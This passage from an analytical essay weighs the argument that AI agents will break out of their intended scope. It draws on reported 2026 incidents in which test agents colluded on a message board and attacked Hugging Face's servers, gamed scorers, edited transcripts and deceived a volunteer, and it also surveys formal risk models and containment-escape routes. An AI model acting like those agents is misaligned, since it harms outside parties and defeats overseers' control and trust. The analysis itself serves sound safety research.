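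An open route also doesn't explain why an agent takes it. Anthropic's research model stopped while it still had its connection. The breakout argument assumes that some route out exists and that a capable agent will find it, so a configuration error that opens a route meets one of the argument's conditions and isn't a competing explanation.

METR cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, which would make those tasks impossible to solve as intended. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

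This fits the earlier calculation, in which an AI tries everything within its scope first and then has little to lose by leaving. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a stuck agent also runs for longer and so has more time to find the message board. The UK tests also support this explanation, though less strongly. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could finish only by going beyond the intended scope, but agents also went beyond it in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

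Developers can fix broken tests, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising when a task is impossible and stopping. But people outside laboratories also ask for impossible things without realising it, such as a place in a gym class that is already full.

### Safeguards that were switched off

In all three sets of tests in 2026, the organisations had switched off some of the protections that the public versions of the models have. These include classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous activity. METR thinks classifiers would probably have blocked many of the steps in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

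Filters can block an action, but they don't remove an agent's reason for attempting it. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests had received their usual safety training, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not a special version trained to comply with every request. The missing filters are therefore a better explanation for why the agents succeeded than for why they tried.

OpenAI has stronger evidence that a model's surroundings affect its behaviour. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. Part of that drop may come from the instructions changing what the model tries to do. The result is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from ordinary chatbots. But one agent was enough to start the message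 board, and if a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained.

### A task about hacking

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, lists several mitigating factors, including that a security test naturally suggests hacking. It also argues that although the AI was in some sense "only doing what it was told", misalignment was always going to work this way. An AI told to make paperclips would also be doing what it was told if it converted the whole world into them.

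This is a good reply to anyone who thinks obedience makes the behaviour harmless. But it doesn't rule out habit as a cause. A model that has practised thousands of attacks might attack whatever it finds, just as a person who tests locks for a living might try a door handle without thinking. Habit plausibly contributed to Anthropic's incidents, where the task was to break into machines and the prompt didn't say which ones.

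Habit explains less of what the OpenAI agents did, because their instructions ruled out other approaches and they repeatedly acknowledged this in their reasoning. AISI's challenge called for attacking a simulated network, but not for deceiving a volunteer with invented people. Neither the chess players nor the gym assistant had been asked to hack anything.

The belief that everything was simulated cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face either. That belief had a large effect in Anthropic's tests and perhaps some effect in AISI's, but in METR's transcripts, agents describe Hugging Face as a real company whose systems they had no permission to enter.

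### Which objective?

Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, says in the university's *What Went Wrong* that AI models will pursue their assigned goal by any means available unless someone trains them not to. AISI likewise says that its agent acted as it did to complete its assigned task.

The best evidence for this kind of explanation is the agents' false belief about the scorer. They already had flags that would have passed, but they kept working for days because they expected the scorer to reject those flags. An agent acting purely from habit would have had no reason to care how it had obtained a flag. These agents chose actions they expected to score well, even though they were wrong about what would.

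Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. This agrees with the studies of reward-seeking, although in this case nobody tested whether changing the agents' beliefs about the scorer would change their behaviour.

Cappos's wording is still too strong. Some agents left the message board, Anthropic's research model stopped, and in 112 of AISI's 122 runs no agent took unauthorised action. Also, OpenAI's assigned goal was to retrieve a flag through a particular weakness, but most of the agents on the board pursued a passing score, which is closer to the proxy reward than to the assignment.

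Many of the agents didn't put their own score first. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Often they thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag illegitimately and expected to be disqualified. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to such an experiment after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Others said they wanted to help their peers.

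An agent that maximised only its own score would have no reason to do that. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents overextended their training to work in teams. It also found that agents adopted each other's goals without much scrutiny. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, which looks more like misplaced obedience than an attempt to maximise any objective.

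Pursuit of an objective is the best single explanation of the Hugging Face attack, but the agents had picked up part of that objective from each other. An engineer who examined only the assigned task, or only the reward for each run, would not have predicted how far the agents would go for the group.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models may be less likely to leave their scope, since only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But good conduct in tests is hard to interpret if a model suspects it is being tested, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes said they were being evaluated.

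Suppose an older model leaves its sandbox in 40% of test scenarios and a newer one in only 3%. If the newer model suspects a test in 90% of the scenarios and always behaves well when it does, it must leave the sandbox in 30% of the rest, which is not much better than the older model's 40%. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the rate is 3% whether or not it suspects a test.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 published malicious software because it had concluded that its surroundings weren't real. A model that thinks someone is testing its honesty has a reason to stay in scope, but one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may see no harm in leaving. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could compare similar scenarios in which a model does and doesn't voice suspicion, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

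### Access as a means to an end

P4, the premise that the system can find and carry out an action outside its scope, now has strong support. The agents in the OpenAI incident defeated barriers that their makers had tested and believed to be secure. But they did it partly by working together, so the result doesn't show that each could have done it alone.

The incidents also support P2 for tasks that an agent can't complete within the rules, or believes it can't. They provide much less evidence about ordinary tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR examined only those that used the message board. More than 90% of those agents joined the attack, but many of the agents that didn't use the board may have finished their work without looking for a way out.

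The Hugging Face case is the most informative about P3, the premise that the objective doesn't rule out leaving. The agents had the limits in writing and could state them correctly, but the limits had too little influence on what most of them did. Some agents with the same instructions refused, which shows that a limit can matter more to an agent than a passing score.

These cases support P1 only if it is read loosely, as the claim that an agent usually does what serves its objective. The agents planned, persisted and responded to what they thought would be rewarded. But they also obstructed each other's work, followed strangers' orders and spent days trying to evade a check that didn't exist.

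The agents collected credentials and gained control of servers, and 66 of the 100 that METR classified gave shared access or infrastructure as a reason for joining the attack. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior from agents with a difficult goal. But the agents seem to have valued access for what it could reveal about the test, and none of this shows that they wanted power for its own sake. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs it had to attack, and appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

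METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and that in the cases it saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer. Signs that agents wanted to hide from people were rare and weak. An agent that wanted lasting control would have cared more about hiding from people than about deceiving the scorer, because only people could switch it off. Samuel Hammond, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved but were not rogue.

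The evidence for this is weakest for the period when the agents gained the most power. METR's investigation covered events through 13 July, but not the following six days, when agents took control of OpenAI's research cluster. It also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse if passing the test had seemed to require it.

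## Whether the idea is precise enough to model

AI agents have now left their test environments to serve an objective, roughly as the breakout argument predicts. Yet critics have long said that the argument is too vague to predict anything. They complain that its terms are undefined, that nobody has modeled it formally, and that no data could count against it. An idea can have one of these faults without the others, though people often conflate them. For example, the saying that a red sky at night means good weather the next day has no formal model behind it, but anyone can check whether it holds.

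### Undefined terms

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, criticises the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Georgia Tech's account, he found that nobody could agree on what the term means. Some computer scientists use it for a machine that matches human intelligence and others for one that surpasses it, and both uses depend on how "human intelligence" is defined.

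The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to a similar complaint about "superintelligence". It cites a half-serious paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size can mean height, weight or volume, and these can give different answers when comparing a person with a long, thin snake, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure. Many useful terms are clear in extreme cases despite being vague in close ones.

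The breakout argument can avoid this dispute, because none of its four premises mentions general intelligence. P4, the premise that the system can find and carry out an action outside its scope, may be true of an agent that is worse than people at most things but good at finding passwords.

Mueller also argues that AI doesn't act autonomously, because people always direct it or train it toward a goal. When it seems to disregard instructions, he blames inconsistencies in those instructions. His example is the boat that circled for points, which he attributes to a glitch in the reward. He has seen similar "alignment gaps" in many regulated industries, where clever people satisfy the rules while doing something bad.

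Most of this is compatible with the breakout argument, which also describes a machine pursuing the goal that people gave it. Mueller disagrees with the argument about what happens next. He says that if a machine does something wrong, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem". He sees no reason to think that misalignment would escalate until people lost control, since an AI would need robots to act for it, and power and infrastructure to maintain itself.

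These are reasonable doubts about an AI takeover but weaker ones about breakout, because people can reprogram a system only after they notice the fault. OpenAI began to investigate nine days after its agents found the credentials for Hugging Face, and the agents needed no robots to enter Hugging Face's servers.

The three tests for breakout (limit, information and objective) make the word precise enough to apply to a transcript. Researchers could measure that precision by having two people separately pick out the breakouts in the same 100 transcripts. If each picks ten, agreement on nine would show that the definition works well, while agreement on only one would be no better than chance.

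The test for whether a system has an objective would probably cause most of the disagreement. Grace describes a range of goal-directed systems, from thermostats upward, which suggests that some systems may not have an objective in any strict sense. P2, the premise that most objectives are best served outside the scope, is also imprecise, because the theorems on power-seeking don't specify how much weight each objective gets. The complaint about imprecise terms therefore no longer has much force against "breakout", but it still applies to "objective" and "most".

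### Cowen's challenge

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him. He said there are many models of COVID and climate change, which people can examine, judge, and test against data, but after about 20 years of serious discussion about AI, "there isn't a single model done". He did not want to dismiss the idea, and he invited its supporters to show their models and assumptions and "join the discourse of science".

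The episode summary that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* helps explain why he set this standard. He thought people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that was far from certain. If someone wants to restrict what others may do, it is fair to ask for more than a plausible story. Cowen doesn't seem to doubt that AI will become powerful, since the Cato Institute's podcast transcript *AI must we act now* lists him among the signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

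Some supporters have since taken part in ordinary scientific debate. In a comment under *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, the author reports that ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted a paper version of the post. To the author's knowledge, it was the first general case for misalignment as an existential risk to appear at such a conference. Its acceptance does not show that supporters have produced a model of the idea.

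Taken literally, Cowen's claim was already false when he made it. Turner and colleagues had published their theorems about power-seeking, and other researchers had built models of how a catastrophe might happen. It is less clear whether any of these was the kind of model he wanted.

### A fault tree

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The outcome to be avoided is at the top. Below each event are the events that could cause it, joined by "and" if all are necessary and by "or" if any one is enough.

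Their tree concerns an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Six conditions must all hold for it to cause a catastrophe:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
- Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People try to make its goals safe and fail, or do not try.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
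- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The containment branch is closest to the breakout argument. It covers failures to limit the AI's self-improvement or to contain the resulting superintelligence. A contained system might escape by persuading its gatekeepers to release it, by using a channel its designers did not anticipate, or by pretending to malfunction so that people switch off the containment.

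Drawing such a tree forces people to be explicit, which makes mistakes easier to find. In one sentence, Barrett and Baum say that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the superintelligence escapes. In the next, they say that the AI gains a decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If the limits on self-improvement have a 50% chance of failing and the later containment independently has a 20% chance, the chance that containment fails is 60% with "or" and 10% with "and". They mark two other connections in the tree "AND/OR?" because researchers don't know which is right.

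Barrett and Baum mark each event in their fault tree only as true or false, without a probability, because many of the events are highly uncertain. They present the tree as a foundation that others could add numbers to. Numbers alone would not make it like an epidemic model, which uses how often people meet and how easily a virus spreads to calculate how many will fall ill. Users of the fault tree have to enter whether an AI escapes, because the tree doesn't calculate this from the AI's objective and circumstances. People can use the tree to organise the breakout argument, but not to test whether it is right.

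### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith breaks a similar chain of events into premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks which bring significant power, such as science or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain from power.

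| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in these ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
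| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith published that figure in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

He warns readers not to rely on the numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He says the premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. Multiplying their probabilities also leaves out some routes to catastrophe, since power-seeking AI could cause one even if some of the premises were false.

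Dividing an argument into more steps can also artificially lower its estimated probability. Someone reluctant to assign any premise more than 90% will give six premises a combined probability of at most 53%. If they split each premise in two, the limit falls to 28%, even though they have learned nothing new. Carlsmith checked for this by restating his argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

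Carlsmith's model is most useful for showing where people disagree. Suppose someone accepts his other numbers but concludes from the incidents of 2026 that safe systems are much harder to build than he thought, and raises the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80%. Their estimate doubles to about 10%. Another person might think the same incidents will frighten companies into being more careful, and lower the probability of the fourth premise instead. Both can see which step they dispute, so Carlsmith has met Cowen's request to show the assumptions. But the numbers come from his judgement, and putting them in a model doesn't correct them if they are wrong.

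One reader of Cowen's challenge built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen found it cool but not actual evidence. That verdict is fair, because the result depends on the author's assumption that deception would overtake oversight. To meet Cowen's challenge, a model has to produce a result that its author did not put in, and someone has to be able to check it.

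### What a model would have to contain

A model that could test the argument for extinction may be very hard to build. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need. They examine the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but do not say whether it is true. The claim leaves open how much optimisation would be needed and whether any real system could achieve it, so it is not a forecast.

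A story about a rocket illustrates what a model needs in order to test an argument. Alice has aimed her rocket straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model that tests Bob's argument can be wrong about many other things, but it must allow the Moon to move. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket will hit it, and Alice will learn nothing about Bob's objection.

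The argument for extinction that they reconstruct has four steps:

- Attempts to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- An agent with an imperfect goal has reasons to disrupt its environment, because it could take apart almost anything for resources.
- Extreme disruption would cause extinction, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings to live. They might also object to milder disruption, which gives the agent a reason to remove them first.
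- Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail by default, because the world offers many ways around them.

The breakout argument uses versions of the first, second and fourth steps. The third belongs to the further claim that breakout leads to extinction.

For each step, Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model must contain to represent the reason given. A model that tests whether people can specify their values can't have actions simply labelled "help" and "harm", because the labels remove the difficulty. A model that tests whether the agent would take its environment apart must let the agent modify almost everything in it. Gather Town, software for virtual conferences, fails here because its objects are inert. The model must also include an outcome that represents extinction, and the closest outcome in the boat-racing video game is a crash.

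One example of the step about restrictions is a robot that seeks power but is good at answering hard questions. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. A model needs at least one of the features in the table's last column.

| Way around the limit | What the robot might do | What a model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acting through others | Promise a person power in return for carrying out its instructions | Other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly |
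| Using tools or copies | Upload its code to a nearby computer | A way for the agent to copy itself |
| Attacking the restriction | Rub out the chalk | Restrictions that exist inside the modelled world |
| Doing something unforeseen | Discover a way to manipulate its overseer into withdrawing the order | Possibilities the agent's designer did not know about |

A theoretical model must also meet two more conditions. Its makers must at least have tried to represent the real situation, and a team of outstanding experts must be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is near-optimal. Without that proof, they could not say for certain what an extreme optimiser would do.

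The last condition conflicts with the rest. Experts can solve some versions of poker, but only because players in the model can't bribe the dealer or steal the chips. The real world has every feature that the argument requires, and nobody can solve it. Between these extremes, each added feature makes the mathematics harder, and Kovarik and colleagues found no example that met all the conditions. They conclude that even if the danger is real, it may be "invisible to current scientific methods". The alternative is to experiment, but that might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it exists.

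Kovarik and colleagues show that simple models leave out something important, and say that a complete one would probably be too complex to solve. This explains why nobody has produced the model that Cowen wanted, but it doesn't prove that nobody can. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might divide the problem into parts and study each in a manageable model. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about how much information a safe objective must contain addresses one such part.

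Kovarik and colleagues also set a higher standard than Cowen did. Climate scientists run simulations and compare the results with measurements, without proving what the best strategy is in their models. Kovarik and colleagues themselves say that an environment that meets every condition except solvability could be useful for experiments. The test environments of 2026 were like this, although their makers didn't intend it.

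### The fixed list of moves

The way a model defines the available actions can determine in advance whether an AI can leave its intended scope. In the usual mathematical model of chess, for example, each position has a fixed list of legal moves. White has 20 at the start. The list comes from outside the modelled world, so no sequence of moves can change it, and the model contains no computer to tamper with. Someone analysing this model would correctly conclude that no strategy, however good, involves leaving the board, but that conclusion follows from the list of moves alone.

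Whether a model is good enough depends on the question, which is why Kovarik and colleagues require modelers to design or choose a model for what they want to study. A standard model of chess is adequate for studying openings, but it is a poor guide to what o1-preview would do in the Palisade Research experiment, where the AI could edit the file that stored the position.

Putting that option into the model is hard because the agent acted by typing commands, with no separate action for cheating. A 50-character command typed with the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard can take about 10<sup>99</sup> forms. Nearly all of them do nothing, and a few rewrite the board. A modeller can't list them all, and a list of only the commands that seem relevant will omit any that nobody thought of.

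A modeller can also assume the opposite answer. Suppose the modeller adds a move, "leave the board", makes it easy, and gives it a higher value than winning. The best strategy is now to leave, but again the result comes from the assumptions. The earlier calculation with 97 end states outside the scope has a mild form of this fault. An informative model would have to let the agent find a way out, or fail to, from a description of the world that did not mention escape.

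A model of breakout could be much smaller than the one Kovarik and colleagues describe, because it would not need to represent extinction or let the agent dismantle almost everything. It would need an objective, a limit inside the modelled world, and a way around that limit that the modeller had not planted as the answer. For example, a program in a small simulated computer could be assigned to sort a list, with a guard process that stops it if it uses too much memory. Researchers could check every short program to see which ones sort the list fastest, and whether those programs disable the guard. This would test P2 in that small world, but it would not show what a trained language model would do in a larger one.

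### A speculative risk

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero, and further observation or research might tell us. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mainly from events that have not happened yet, so more observation is unlikely to settle it.

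They also doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI risk. They argue that a well-founded probability comes either from a group of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

The AI Futures authors reply that nuclear war is not so different. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. In a separate debate, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would also put either risk at 0% or 100%. The authors admit that AI is the harder case but think the difference is one of degree, and these examples support that view.

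AI Futures' more important objection is that people should sometimes act on speculative risks. In March 2020, Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan. "Base-raters" found the world hard to model and trusted that very bad outcomes are rare. Cowen leaned toward the growthers. AI Futures points out that the base-raters' caution about unproven assumptions would have been a reason not to prepare for the pandemic. Although Cowen now uses COVID as an example of a risk with proper models, people had to make important decisions about it before those models had much data.

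Scott Alexander makes a similar criticism of Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cowen had written that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that existential risk from AI was a distant possibility like every other imagined future, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander thinks this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He argues that if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a reason to relax.

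Past events do not settle how large the risk is either, because the estimate depends on which events we choose. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming. None killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species wiped out and replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't justify assuming safety, but it doesn't justify any other estimate either. He says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. By that rule, an object whose colour we know nothing about has a 50% chance of being red, a 50% chance of being blue and a 50% chance of being green, which adds up to 150%. His own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction comes from long thought about the subject, not from this rule, but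 it is the kind of personal judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. His essay shows that Cowen can't infer safety from the lack of a model, but it doesn't provide one.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not make the inference that Alexander criticises. They recommend research on risks, monitoring of AI failures, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, partly because these measures would help even if they are wrong about AI. But they oppose using probabilities that nobody can justify to restrict who may build powerful AI.

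### What the evidence can test

Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, which they define as a risk that research could resolve, so they can't also hold that the argument is untestable. They predict that if a company asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, the company will shut it down and redesign it. They expect a dangerously literal machine to be found out early, because systems have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts them with important ones.

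The Hugging Face attack only partly fits this prediction. OpenAI locked away the main model involved, but the test that exposed the problem also harmed another company. And some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public and so had passed whatever earlier tests OpenAI required.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to catch deceptive systems through audits, monitoring and other layers of defence. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would work against much more capable AI. It compares this difference to the one between ordinary computer security, where defenders assume they can trust their own tools, and espionage, where an agency must also worry about whether its staff are loyal. The incidents don't show which view is right, because the agents involved were not far beyond human ability.

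Breakout itself is now common enough to model in the way Cowen described. A simple version multiplies four quantities:

breakouts = number of runs × share the agent can't finish within its scope × chance that it finds a way out × chance that it takes it

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times. The agent can't finish 20% of the tasks within the rules, finds a way out in 5% of those cases, and takes half of those opportunities. The company should expect 50 breakouts. Researchers can measure each quantity separately and then check the predicted total against the actual number of breakouts.

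The formula also makes a testable prediction. If the company replaces half of the impossible tasks with possible ones, the number of breakouts should fall to 25. If it stays near 50, the agents are breaking out for some reason other than the one the argument gives, such as habit.

This version assumes that the runs don't affect each other, which was false at OpenAI, where agents recruited one another. An epidemic model can easily account for this. If each agent that breaks out leads half an agent, on average, to follow it, then the first 50 lead to another 25, those to another 12 or 13, and so on, for a total of 100. If each leads more than one to follow, the number grows until few agents are left to recruit. So the complaint that breakout can't be modelled no longer holds for ordinary agents. But researchers lack good data, because laboratories found the 2026 cases by looking back through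 their records and don't know how many agents had an opportunity to break out and ignored it.

Defenders of the argument could still make it untestable if they count an agent leaving its scope as confirmation, but dismiss good behaviour as waiting for a better opportunity, as Bostrom warned a superintelligence might. If leaving is evidence for the argument, staying must be evidence against it, although that evidence may be much weaker.

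Suppose someone is 50% sure that a model would break out whenever doing so would serve its objective. They think a series of tests would reveal this 20% of the time if it were true, and would raise a false alarm 1% of the time if it were not. A breakout in the tests should make them about 95% sure. A clean result should lower their confidence only a little, to about 45%. Repeated clean results should lower it further, provided the tests differ enough for each to have a separate chance of exposing the model. A defender of the claim whose confidence never falls, however many varied tests the model passes, is no longer letting evidence count against it.

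No comparable test exists for the claim that breakout will lead to takeover. One reply to Cowen's challenge is that it would have been hard to model, 10 million years ago, the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate, so an observer would have had to tell a speculative story about the invention of weapons.

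The example shows that a threat can be real before any data could reveal it. But we remember that story because it came true, and an observer at the time could have told equally good stories about many other animals. So Cowen's demand for data is still a fair challenge to anyone confident that AI will take over, even though the lack of data doesn't show that it won't.
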